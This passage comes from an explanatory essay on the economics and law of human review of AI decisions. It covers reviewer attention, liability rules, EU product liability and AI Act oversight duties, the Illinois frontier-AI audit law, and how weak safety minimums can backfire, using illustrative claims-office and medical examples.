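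The second stage tested the first stage's predictions by having each participant judge 40 statements, eight under each of five policies, in random order. Accuracy under every policy was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and sent the rest to people. Showing people the AI's probability on those remaining cases made no detectable difference. Most of the gain came from deciding whether the AI or a person should handle each case, and hardly any came from the two working on the same case.

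The rule also affects attention, because it takes the easy cases out of the reviewer's queue. Suppose a model gets 1 percent of 10,000 claims wrong. It is confident about 8,000 claims, 20 of which are wrong, and unsure about 2,000, 80 of which are wrong. Reviewers who see only the uncertain claims encounter an error in every 25 files instead of every 100. Accuracy pay that gets them to catch half of the errors costs $12.50 per correct claim instead of $50. With the exponential catch curve and no attention problem, the office would spend 6.0 minutes on each uncertain claim and none on the others. Its review bill would fall from about $32,200 a month to $12,000, and the number of wrong letters would rise from 20 to 24. Twenty of those would come from claims nobody had reviewed, so the office would still need to check a random sample of the confident claims to learn whether the model's confidence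 was justified.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen with a much better AI. In an August 2026 revision, they replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of that year, and kept their earlier measurements of human accuracy. The best policy still sent a substantial but much smaller share of statements to people, and it was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. On this task, at least, people now add little, so there is little reason to pay them to review attentively.

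For that estimate, Agarwal and colleagues assume that a person's accuracy on a case depends only on the AI's probability for that case. Someone who sees a figure of 70 percent would then try just as hard after a hundred statements that the AI got right as after a hundred in which it made frequent mistakes. Their tests support this for GPT-4o over a session of 40 statements, though they found some violations. They did not test whether people become less careful over months of seeing almost no errors. Participants also learned the right answer after every statement. A claims reviewer rarely learns that an approved letter was wrong, so errors that would make a participant more careful can go unnoticed.

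The two experiments may have reached different results because they gave reviewers different information about accuracy. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had one accuracy figure for the whole job, and a figure such as 85 percent gave them little help in choosing which applications to study. The fact-checkers had a probability for each statement and could focus on the statements that most needed checking. If this explains the difference, a firm that upgrades its model should tell reviewers which cases the model is more likely to get wrong and worry less about hiding its overall accuracy.

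### The same budget and a lower catch rate

These results matter most to a firm that assumes its oversight hasn't changed because its oversight budget hasn't. Suppose the claims office has a 1 percent model and pays for 3.2 minutes of review on each of its 10,000 claims. If its reviewers lose concentration and α falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the catch rate drops from 80 to 55 percent. The office still spends $32,200 a month, but 45 wrong letters go out instead of 20, and residual harm rises from $6.00 to $13.42 a claim. The model also seems to have improved, because reviewers report 55 errors instead of 80.

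With α at 0.25, lengthening reviews to the optimal 3.7 minutes would lower the office's total cost by only 3 cents a claim. Getting α back to 0.5 would lower it by $2.47 a claim. The office could therefore spend up to about $24,500 a month on keeping its reviewers attentive before longer reviews became the better choice.

Planted errors might cost less than that. Suppose the office plants 500 errors a month, each costing $10 to prepare, and reviewers catch 80 percent of them for a $10 bonus each. Preparation would cost $5,000, bonuses $4,000, and the extra reviewing time about $1,600, for a total of $10,600, or $1.06 a claim. The office would also learn its catch rate to within about four percentage points each month, which it needs to know whether or not it pays bonuses. The bonuses would be worth the money only if they restored most of the lost attention, and the experiments do not settle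 whether they would. An office can find out by paying the bonus to half of its reviewers, planting errors in everyone's queue, and comparing the two groups' catch rates.

A bonus also can't restore skill that reviewers have lost. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model, credited to Singh and colleagues, in which people gain skill by working on cases that the AI gets wrong and lose it when they leave cases to the AI. As the AI improves, people must work on a larger share of cases themselves to keep their skill constant. If they lose a tenth as much skill by leaving a case to the AI as they gain by working on one it gets wrong, they must work on 50 percent of cases when the AI fails on 10 percent, and on 91 percent when it fails on 1 percent. They could work on fewer cases if they also learned from checking correct answers, but the paper infers from research on automation bias, the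 tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, that they learn little that way.

In this model, an office that wants to keep able reviewers must pay them for work that its AI could do, and it must pay for more of that work as the AI improves. Planted errors may help here too, because a reviewer who finds one and then sees the explanation gets some of the practice that the AI no longer provides. For this to work, the office would have to show reviewers the errors they missed as well as the ones they caught.

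## How does liability change the amount of checking?

Even with attentive reviewers, the claims office checks less than its claimants would want, because it bears only L, or $1,000, of the $3,000 (H) that a wrong letter costs everyone together. Putting H in place of L in the formula for the best review time gives (1/α) × ln(αpH/c), the time that minimizes the cost of review plus all of the harm. With the 1 percent model, that time is 5.4 minutes, which leaves $2 of harm a claim, compared with $6 after the office's 3.2 minutes. (These numbers are illustrative, as before.)

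The two review times differ by (1/α) × ln(H/L), or 2.2 minutes, whenever the error rate p is high enough for the office to review claims. A better model therefore doesn't narrow the gap in that range, and the shorter reviews cost all parties combined $1.80 a claim. The office stops reviewing when p falls to 0.2 percent, while the best policy for everyone would be to continue until p falls to about 0.07 percent. Between those rates the gap shrinks, and at 0.1 percent the missing review costs only 19 cents a claim.

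According to *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell's 2005 survey of the economics of accident law, firms take care even without liability when customers can observe how risky each firm is, because customers will pay more for a safer one. If customers know only the average risk, a firm that takes more care can't charge more for it, so without liability no firm takes any. People buying home insurance are closer to the second case, since they can't look up how often each insurer wrongly refuses a claim.

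### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for the harm. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they took less than due care, a standard that courts set. In Shavell's basic model, either rule leads to the best level of care if damages equal the harm and the courts set the standard correctly.

Under strict liability, the claims office pays its claimants' $2,000 loss as well as its own $1,000 loss, so it prefers to review each claim for 5.4 minutes. Under a negligence rule that requires 5.4 minutes, complying costs the office about $6.08 a claim, of which $5.42 is for review and 67 cents is its own losses. If it reviews for less time, it pays for all the harm, and its cost is at least $7.42 a claim. The office therefore complies, and claimants bear the remaining $1.33 a claim in losses.

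Because the office doesn't pay that $1.33, it handles too many claims. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) first showed that strict liability controls both care and activity levels, while negligence controls only care. This weakness of negligence matters more when a better model makes each claim cheap enough for the office to take on several times as many.

Courts nonetheless mostly use negligence and keep strict liability for a few especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. They generally also require the activity to be uncommon, a restriction Shavell (2018) criticizes in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. Deciding insurance claims with AI is neither very dangerous nor, by now, very unusual, so a court would probably ask whether the office had been careful enough.

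### When the standard is a number of minutes

A court that applies strict liability needs to know only the harm. To apply negligence correctly, it must also know how much care would have been best and how much the firm took. The standard leaves out any part of care that the court can't observe, so firms neglect that part. Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the mirror.

A court can't observe how closely reviewers in a claims office read. Suppose they spend the required 5.4 minutes but lose concentration, so that α falls from 0.5 to 0.25. They catch 74 percent of errors instead of 93 percent, and the harm rises from $2 to $7.75 a claim. Because the office has met the standard, it bears only $2.58 of the $7.75. Under strict liability it would bear all of it, and would have three times as much reason to find out what its reviewers miss.

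A standard set in minutes also fixes the amount of checking while the model improves. Suppose a court rules that due care with a 2 percent model is 6.8 minutes of checking, the best amount for everyone with that model. When the office later adopts better models, the standard is still 6.8 minutes.

| p | Review time without liability | Best time for everyone | Review time under a fixed 6.8-minute standard |
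|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.6 min | 6.8 min | 6.8 min |
| 1% | 3.2 min | 5.4 min | 6.8 min |
| 0.5% | 1.8 min | 4.0 min | 4.0 min |
| 0.2% | none | 2.2 min | 2.2 min |
| 0.05% | none | none | none |

With the 1 percent model, the office reviews for longer than is worthwhile, which wastes 39 cents a claim. Once p falls below about 0.85 percent, complying costs the office more than paying for all the harm. It then ignores the standard, expects to lose in court, and reviews for the time that is best for everyone. Shavell finds more generally that if courts set due care far too high, injurers choose to be negligent and take the best level of care anyway. An outdated standard therefore does limited damage, as long as a negligent firm pays for all the harm.

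Courts could also lower the standard as models improve. In the example, each halving of the error rate would cut the review time required for due care by 1.4 minutes, and below 0.07 percent a firm that reviewed nothing would not be negligent. But the firm would have to prove that the error rate was that low, which takes about 4,500 claims without an error. Courts also hear only cases in which something went wrong, often years later, so they are poorly placed to notice that a model has become very good.

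Firms that can't predict what a court will decide tend to check more than the standard requires, because a few extra minutes of review reduce the chance that a court will underestimate their care and make them pay for the whole loss. In Shavell's analysis, this holds if courts' errors are not too widely spread. Uncertain law may therefore keep review times up for a while after better models have made long reviews unnecessary.

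### Claimants who don't sue and firms that can't pay

Many people who receive a wrong refusal never sue. Suppose 30 percent do. Under strict liability, the office expects to pay claimants $600 for each error instead of $2,000, so it reviews for 4.2 minutes instead of 5.4. Under a negligence rule with a 5.4-minute standard, it still reviews for 5.4 minutes, because falling slightly short would make it liable for every error that reviewers miss. Negligence therefore works better than strict liability when enforcement is weak, but it would also fail if fewer than about 27 percent of claimants sued. Shavell's remedy is to divide the damages by the chance that the injurer has to pay them. At 30 percent, each successful claimant would get about $6,700.

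A firm's assets also limit the effect of liability. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it causes. One wrong letter won't bankrupt an insurer, but a faulty update could produce thousands in a week, and some uses of AI carry much larger risks. If an error could cause $10 million of harm, an uninsured firm with only $1 million will review as if the error cost $1 million. By the formula, this shortens the best review time by 4.6 minutes. Higher damages wouldn't help, because the firm couldn't pay those either.

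### Should the developer pay or the operator?

So far the office has paid for every error, but a court could instead make the company that built the AI model pay. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares the two arrangements in a theoretical model.

The operator in the model is an expert, such as a doctor who must choose between a safe treatment and a risky one. The risky treatment is worth more to her, but it harms patients whose condition is unsuitable for it. An AI system recommends one of the two. Its reliability is the probability that its information is sound, in which case its recommendation is correct. Otherwise it is hallucinating and is equally likely to recommend either treatment, so an AI with 80 percent reliability is right 90 percent of the time.

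The doctor can pay to verify a recommendation. Verification finds a hallucination with a fixed probability and never raises a false alarm. If she harms a patient, she loses some reputation no matter who pays the damages. Everyone knows the baseline reliability of the developer's system. The developer can spend money to raise it, but the doctor can't see how much it has spent.

De Chiara and colleagues give an example in which a risky treatment is worth 4 to the doctor, harm to a patient costs 20, and the doctor's lost reputation costs 4. The treatment is unsuitable for 30 percent of patients. Verification costs 0.2 and finds 80 percent of hallucinations. If the doctor is liable, she bears every consequence of her choice, so she does what is best for everyone. By the paper's formulas, she ignores the AI if its reliability is below 14 percent, verifies its go-aheads for the risky treatment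 between 14 and 89 percent, and follows them unverified above that. If the developer is liable, she risks only her reputation, so she follows every go-ahead without verifying it, even from a very unreliable AI.

Making the doctor liable has a drawback too, because the developer then spends nothing on reliability. It pays no damages and can't charge for an improvement the doctor can't see. A liable developer does invest in reliability. The table applies the paper's formulas to the same case. Total value is the developer's and the doctor's combined gains after they have paid for the harm.

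| Baseline reliability | Operator liable: total value | Operator liable: patients harmed | Developer liable: final reliability | Developer liable: total value | Developer liable: patients harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.50 | 2.1% | 48% | 0.23 | 7.8% |
| 50% | 1.12 | 1.5% | 63% | 0.99 | 5.5% |
| 80% | 2.04 | 0.6% | 89% | 2.19 | 1.6% |

Developer liability becomes better than operator liability once the baseline reaches about 65 percent. De Chiara and colleagues prove more generally that operator liability can give a higher total value only if it leads the operator to verify. If the operator would follow the AI without checking, making the operator liable brings no benefit and removes the developer's reason to improve the AI. Developer liability always gives the higher total once the baseline is high enough. They conclude that the best rule may change as the technology matures,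 with operators liable while AI still needs checking and developers liable later.

In the last row of the table, where the baseline is 80 percent, developer liability gives the higher total, but more than twice as many patients are harmed. The total is higher because doctors who don't verify give the risky treatment more often when it is the right one, and they save the cost of verifying. A regulator who cares more about injuries than about missed treatments could reasonably depart from the advice above and keep operators liable for longer.

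### A better baseline that ends useful checking

A doctor with a lot of reputation to lose verifies some recommendations even when the developer pays the damages. If her loss of reputation in the example is 20 instead of 4, she verifies until the AI's reliability reaches 83 percent. Verification would be worthwhile until 96 percent, but she stops earlier because she doesn't count the patient's losses.

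Suppose the AI's baseline reliability is just under 82 percent. The developer knows that the doctor will find four in five hallucinations, so it invests little, and reliability ends up at 83 percent. The doctor verifies, and 0.5 percent of patients are harmed. If research elsewhere then raises the baseline very slightly, she expects reliability above 83 percent and stops verifying, which is sensible given what she stands to lose. The developer now has to pay for every hallucination she follows, so it raises reliability to 91 percent. But 1.4 percent of patients are harmed, almost three times as many as before, and total value falls by about 2 percent.

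Model quality and checking are substitutes here too, but different parties choose them. Each party relies on the other's effort, so improving either quality or checking can backfire. De Chiara and colleagues show that when a doctor gets better at spotting hallucinations, the developer can respond by choosing an inefficiently low level of reliability.

The case for developer liability depends largely on the assumption that the operator can't see what the developer has spent on reliability. If reliability were public, doctors would pay more for a better AI, developers would therefore invest in it, and operator liability would be best by every measure. An office that tests models on its own claims is closer to that situation, and there developer liability might do nothing for claimants. Suppose that for each wrong letter the developer pays the claimant's $2,000 loss and the office bears its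 own $1,000 loss. As long as the office still reviews, 0.2 percent of its letters go out wrong whatever the model's error rate. The developer therefore pays an average of $4 a claim in damages, and halving the error rate wouldn't reduce that, although the developer could charge the office for the review time saved.

### Checking that only moves the bill

Under a third arrangement, the operator is liable unless she verified the AI's recommendation, in which case the developer is liable. De Chiara and colleagues call this conditional liability and find that it leads to too much verification. In the original case, where reputation is worth 4, if a court can see what the doctor's check found, she keeps verifying until the AI's reliability reaches 93 percent, although it would be best to stop at 89 percent.

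The result is worse if the court can see only that she checked. With the same numbers, she verifies whenever reliability is below 95 percent and then gives the risky treatment even if she has found a hallucination. The check costs 0.2 and protects her from a lawsuit, but the patient is no safer than with no check at all. Someone auditing her oversight spending would still conclude that she was conscientious. Conditional liability also gives the developer no reason to invest once the AI is reliable enough for operators to stop checking.

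A rule that rewards firms for having a human in the loop therefore needs evidence of what the human found and how they responded. Collecting this evidence and arguing over it in court is expensive, which De Chiara and colleagues see as one of the few remaining reasons to prefer plain operator liability. Their other conditions for preferring it are that checking is worth its cost, the AI is moderately reliable, and the operator has little reputation at stake.

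The paper contains no data on how operators or developers respond to liability. It also assumes that both can pay damages in full. If they can't, De Chiara and colleagues expect that the best liability rule would change and that regulation might be needed before any harm occurs. They cite Hay and Spier, who found that making manufacturers pay whatever users can't may help.

### Reviewers who take the blame

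The expert in that model decides whether to check and bears the consequences. A claims reviewer initials the letter but controls neither the model's quality nor the time she gets for each file. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that complex automated systems tend to leave the blame with someone in her position. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person who is a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

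Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and the *Los Angeles Times* reported "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Elish opens with a more recent case, in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 and the safety driver faced possible criminal charges.

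The objection to human review is that a firm may keep reviewers so that they take the blame for errors. A reviewer who has 3.2 minutes for each claim misses a fifth of the errors even when she works exactly as the office intends. If claimants had to sue her personally, most would recover little, because she has far less money to pay a judgment than her employer does. The office's loss from each missed error, L, would stay at $1,000, so it would have no reason to give her more time.

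Under vicarious liability, which exists in many legal systems, an employer is liable for harm that its employees negligently cause at work. The office pays the damages whether the court blames the reviewer or the office's procedures. That gives it a reason to prevent errors, and it is the party that can lengthen reviews, plant test errors or buy a better model. Vicarious liability is therefore a better answer to Elish's objection than removing the reviewer, at least where money is concerned. It doesn't protect the reviewer from dismissal, prosecution or bad press, and it may not apply if the office uses outside contractors or licensed professionals who are legally responsible for their own decisions.

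Giving reviewers some personal stake may still be useful, but it has to match what they control. Penalizing a reviewer for missing a planted error that colleagues usually catch meets this condition fairly well, while blaming a reviewer for one error among thousands of letters mostly punishes bad luck.

### What EU law provides

The European Union has chosen strict liability for developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), counts software as a product. Injured people must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires.

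The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to bring their national laws into line. AI systems already on the market before that date stay under the 1985 directive that it replaces. The original text covered only products placed on the market after 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a product launched on that day. The European Union corrected the wording to "after 8 December 2026" in May 2026.

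Several provisions affect the choice between a better model and more checking:

- A developer's liability to the injured person does not shrink because someone else also contributed to the damage. If a hospital's doctor should have caught the AI's mistake, the patient can still recover the full amount from the developer, who may then be able to claim part of it back from the hospital under national law.
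- A contract can't limit what the developer owes the injured person, so a warning that users must verify the output doesn't work as a waiver.
- A model is not defective merely because a better one exists. A developer that keeps selling an older, less accurate model is not liable for that reason alone.
- Courts presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. They can also presume one if the technology is too complex for the claimant to prove a defect that is likely.

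These rules put the EU close to De Chiara and colleagues' developer liability, which encourages investment in reliability and weakens the operator's reasons to check. The directive makes an operator liable only if it also counts as a manufacturer, which can happen if it builds a model for its own use, or substantially modifies someone else's and puts it into service. An insurer that retrains a bought model on its own claims data might take on the developer's liability, depending on how courts read "substantial modification".

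The directive changes very little for the claims office. It covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of personal data. A refused insurance payment is none of these, although a family whose house deteriorated because they couldn't afford repairs might try to argue that this was damage to property. Most of the gap between L and H in the office is outside the directive, and the hospital's patients are the ones who gain.

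National law still governs claims that an operator was careless. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier to prove. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that the AI had caused the damage (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*). In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025, and its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) made it official on 6 October. A claimant who wants to show that an office reviewed its AI's refusals too hastily must therefore rely on the ordinary rules of proof in their own country.

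## What do laws that require oversight or audits achieve?

Liability makes a firm pay after something has gone wrong, but lawmakers can also act earlier. They have a reason to do so in the claims office, which reviews each claim for 3.2 minutes when it uses the 1 percent model, although 5.4 minutes would be best for everyone. They could require the office to spend a set time reviewing each claim, which regulates an input. They could cap the share of letters sent with errors, which regulates an outcome and lets the office choose its method. Or they could require the office to hire an independent auditor and publish the findings, in the hope that customers or officials will act on them.

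### A five-minute minimum

Suppose a law requires at least five minutes of human review for every claim, and attentive reviewers then catch 92 percent of errors, whichever model the office uses. These numbers are illustrative.

| p | Review time without the rule | Extra review cost per claim | Harm without the rule | Harm with the rule | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.4 min | $0 | $6.00 | $6.00 | $0 |
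| 2% | 4.6 min | $0.39 | $6.00 | $4.93 | $0.68 |
| 1% | 3.2 min | $1.78 | $6.00 | $2.46 | $1.76 |
| 0.5% | 1.8 min | $3.17 | $6.00 | $1.23 | $1.60 |
| 0.2% | none | $5.00 | $6.00 | $0.49 | $0.51 |
| 0.1% | none | $5.00 | $3.00 | $0.25 | −$2.25 |

The rule costs $1.78 a claim and prevents $3.54 of harm with the 1 percent model, but it costs $5 and prevents only $2.75 with the 0.1 percent model. It has no effect when p is above about 2.4 percent, because the office already reviews claims for longer than the rule requires, and it costs more than it saves when p is below about 0.18 percent. A five-minute requirement that was sensible for one model could therefore waste money on every claim a few years later.

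The table also assumes that reviewers stay attentive. If α falls below 0.32, five minutes of review leave more harm than the original 3.2 minutes did.

A required minimum review time also makes a better model less valuable to the office. Halving p from 1 to 0.5 percent saves the office $1.39 a claim without the rule but only 41 cents with it, because reviewers would have caught most of the extra errors anyway. In the earlier example, where that halving raises the price of the model by $1.00 a claim, the office buys the 0.5 percent model without the rule and the 1 percent model if it must review for five minutes. The rule still reduces harm from $6.00 to $2.46, but harm would have fallen to $1.23 if the office had kept the better model.

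### What the EU AI Act asks of reviewers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight but does not specify how much time people must spend on it. Its main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. Article 14 requires the provider, the firm that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. This includes understanding its limits, staying aware that they may rely on it too much, overriding its output and stopping it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

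The act gives little guidance on how many people that takes. It sets a number only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. For other systems, a deployer could argue that one trained reviewer with 30 seconds per case is enough, and a regulator could answer that "necessary support" includes time. The guidelines that the European Commission must write on both articles may resolve this.

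Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include hiring and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The EU attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

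The Omnibus did not change the text of Articles 14 and 26, but it changed the rules around them. For AI in some regulated products, the Commission may now limit Article 14 where the product's own safety law protects people at least as well. The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, the act's general duty on staff knowledge. Firms must "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it. Article 4 is probably the only one of these duties that applies to the claims office, because Annex III covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance but not household claims.

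Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Such an exemption can discourage upgrades. If the five-minute minimum applied only to newly adopted models, an office that kept its 1 percent model would pay $5.22 a claim for review and errors, while one that switched to a 0.5 percent model at the same price would pay $5.41. The office would therefore keep the old model, and harm would stay at $6.00 a claim instead of falling to $1.23.

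### Can required oversight make things worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they have two faults. First, the evidence suggests that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, since they often follow bad advice and override good advice. Second, the promise of oversight makes systems seem legitimate when an agency could not otherwise defend them, and it lets the agency and its supplier avoid responsibility for them. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm.

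The claims office illustrates the second fault. Suppose clerks working by hand get 1.5 percent of claims wrong. A regulator would normally reject a model that gets 5 percent wrong, but approves this one because a person will review every decision for five minutes. The model's errors are so hard to see that α is only 0.02, and reviewers catch about 10 percent of them. About 4.5 percent of letters now go out wrong, three times as many as before, even though a reviewer has initialed each one and the office has complied with the law.

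Defenders of oversight duties can reply that the fault lies in vague rules. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe what a more precise duty might contain. They define oversight as a deliberate activity that an organization assigns to particular people and trains them to do, and they judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Reviewers need time, resources, clear responsibilities, and enough control over the system to act on what they find. The researchers share much of Green's concern, and warn that oversight of the kind Elish criticizes creates an illusion of human control.

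A law can require review time and training, but neither would have helped in the example, where the reviewers had five minutes and couldn't see the errors. A required catch rate would have exposed the problem, because the office would have failed to show with planted-error tests that its reviewers found 92 percent of errors. The regulator would then have had no reason to approve the model because of the review. The reply to Green therefore works where reviewers can find the errors, and a law can establish that only by requiring a test. Even a tested catch rate becomes wasteful when the model gets very good, though, because it requires the same review time with any model.

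### A ceiling on errors

A cap on wrong letters avoids that waste. If the law allows one wrong letter in 1,500, the office must review each claim for 10 minutes with the 10 percent model, 5.4 minutes with the 1 percent model and 0.8 minutes with the 0.1 percent model. These times are best for everyone. The office can stop reviewing once the model alone meets the cap. It also gets the full benefit of any improvement in the model, so it has no reason to buy a worse one.

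The cap is this accurate only if the regulator knows how skilled the reviewers are. If α were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the best cap would be one wrong letter in 750. An office that had to meet the stricter cap with the 1 percent model would review for 10.8 minutes instead of 8.1 and waste 77 cents a claim, which is less than the five-minute rule wastes with the 0.1 percent model.

Measuring compliance is harder. Showing with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one letter in 1,500 is wrong requires rechecking about 4,500 letters and finding no errors. At eight minutes a letter, that costs $36,000, or 30 cents a claim for an office that handles 10,000 claims a month and checks once a year. An office with 500 claims a month would have to recheck three-quarters of its year's work. Offices well within the cap would often fail the check, just as good models often fail an office's own tests.

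A regulator could instead take on the burden of proof and penalize an office only if the 4,500 letters contained at least seven errors. An office with an error rate exactly at the cap would then be penalized about 3 percent of the time, while an office with twice the permitted rate would avoid a penalty about 61 percent of the time. Either test would also miss errors the checkers can't see.

Perhaps for these reasons, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy (Article 15) but sets no numerical threshold.

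### What an audit changes

An audit lengthens reviews only if it gives someone a reason to change what they do. Suppose an auditor publishes the claims office's error rate, and each wrong letter then costs the office another $1,000 in lost customers. With the 1 percent model, the office would lengthen its reviews from 3.2 to 4.6 minutes, and harm would fall from $6 to $3 a claim. If the auditor checked only whether the office followed its own manual, and the manual set reviews at 3.2 minutes, the office would pass and nothing would change.

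Illinois has passed the first US law that requires audits of large AI developers. Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audit requirement applies to companies that develop frontier models, the most capable kind, and earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York have similar frontier laws, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

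The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In its framework, the developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures its models and governs itself. LegiScan's synopsis lists these topics but no minimum number of safety staff, minimum hours of review or maximum error rate. Because the developer writes the framework, it largely sets the standard that the auditor applies.

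A developer could therefore decide that a better model needs less monitoring, rewrite its framework and still pass. However, it must publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reports that developers must also send the state summaries, by default every three months, of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of frontier models. These documents could reveal a cut in oversight, but they don't have to include staff numbers, unlike the transparency reports that the EU requires from very large online platforms.

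What an audit achieves depends largely on the auditor. The law includes rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, mentions a bar on financial ties. But the developer still chooses its auditor, who may want the job again the next year. California's AB 1405, a 2025 bill, provides for a state register of AI auditors. This would make it easier to see who is doing the work, but it wouldn't require any firm to commission an audit or employ a reviewer.

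The state enforces the Illinois act, which provides for civil penalties but gives injured people no right to sue under it. The act also exempts some information from public records requests, which limits how much outsiders can learn. Nobody yet knows whether the audits will change what developers spend, because the first audits are more than a year away.

### Which firm should the rule cover?

Illinois regulates the firms that build the most capable models, while many other proposals target the firms that adapt those models to a particular use. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule aimed only at the adapting firms can reduce safety.

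In the paper's simplest model, a creator brings a general-purpose model up to some level of safety, and a specialist then adapts it and may add more. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two firms share. Each firm pays for the safety it adds, and the cost rises with the square of the amount. A regulator can set a minimum for the creator's model, the specialist's finished product or both. In the table, one unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, the firms split revenue equally, and adding x units of safety costs x². The last row is an example from the paper, and the other rows apply the paper's formulas.

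| Minimum safety required | Creator adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 from the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 from the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.40 from the creator | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 from the creator, 1.00 from the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

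A minimum safety of 0.40 makes the finished product less safe than the 0.50 it reaches without a rule. The minimum guarantees the creator that the specialist will reach 0.40 even if the creator does nothing. The creator can then spend nothing and collect half of the revenue, which is 0.20 at a safety of 0.40 and more than the 0.19 profit it earned by contributing. The specialist does all of the work, has no reason to go beyond the minimum, and ends up with a fifth of its former profit.

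In this example, setting a minimum for the specialist alone lowers safety if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.50, and has no effect if it is lower. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't backfire, although the creator may still push most of the work onto the specialist, as in the third row. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak minimum backfires for any division of revenue between the firms, unless one firm takes it all. They also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which firms invest in performance as well as safety, and again found that a minimum for the specialist backfired when it was just below the unregulated level.

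Legal minimums for both firms can raise safety and profits together. In the last row, safety doubles and each firm earns a third more than without rules. The firms couldn't reach this result with an informal promise. If the creator added 0.50, the specialist would raise its own profit to 0.31 by adding only 0.25, which would cut the creator's profit to 0.13. The creator foresees this and adds less. The law makes each firm's promise credible, which may be one reason some firms ask for regulation.

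The risk that a weak minimum will backfire depends on firms already providing some safety voluntarily. In the model they do so because customers pay for it. Where customers can't see how safe a product is, as in the claims office, unregulated firms may provide almost no safety, so a weak minimum has little to displace. The model also measures safety on a single scale, so the specialist can make up for anything the creator leaves out. In practice, a hospital that adapts a general-purpose model may be unable to repair faults it can't detect. Laufer and colleagues offer no data on actual firms, so their result can't predict a law's effects, but it is a reason to look at who is covered and how strict the rule is.

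The AI Act places duties on both the provider that builds a high-risk system and the deployer that uses it. Its coverage is weaker when a firm turns someone else's general-purpose system into a high-risk one. Under Article 25, the adapting firm replaces the original developer as the provider of that system and takes on the provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the original developer must still provide certain help, including technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. But a developer is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Most of the burden then falls on the adapting firm, an arrangement that Laufer and colleagues warn about if the requirements turn out to be weak.

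## Does insurance raise or lower spending on oversight?

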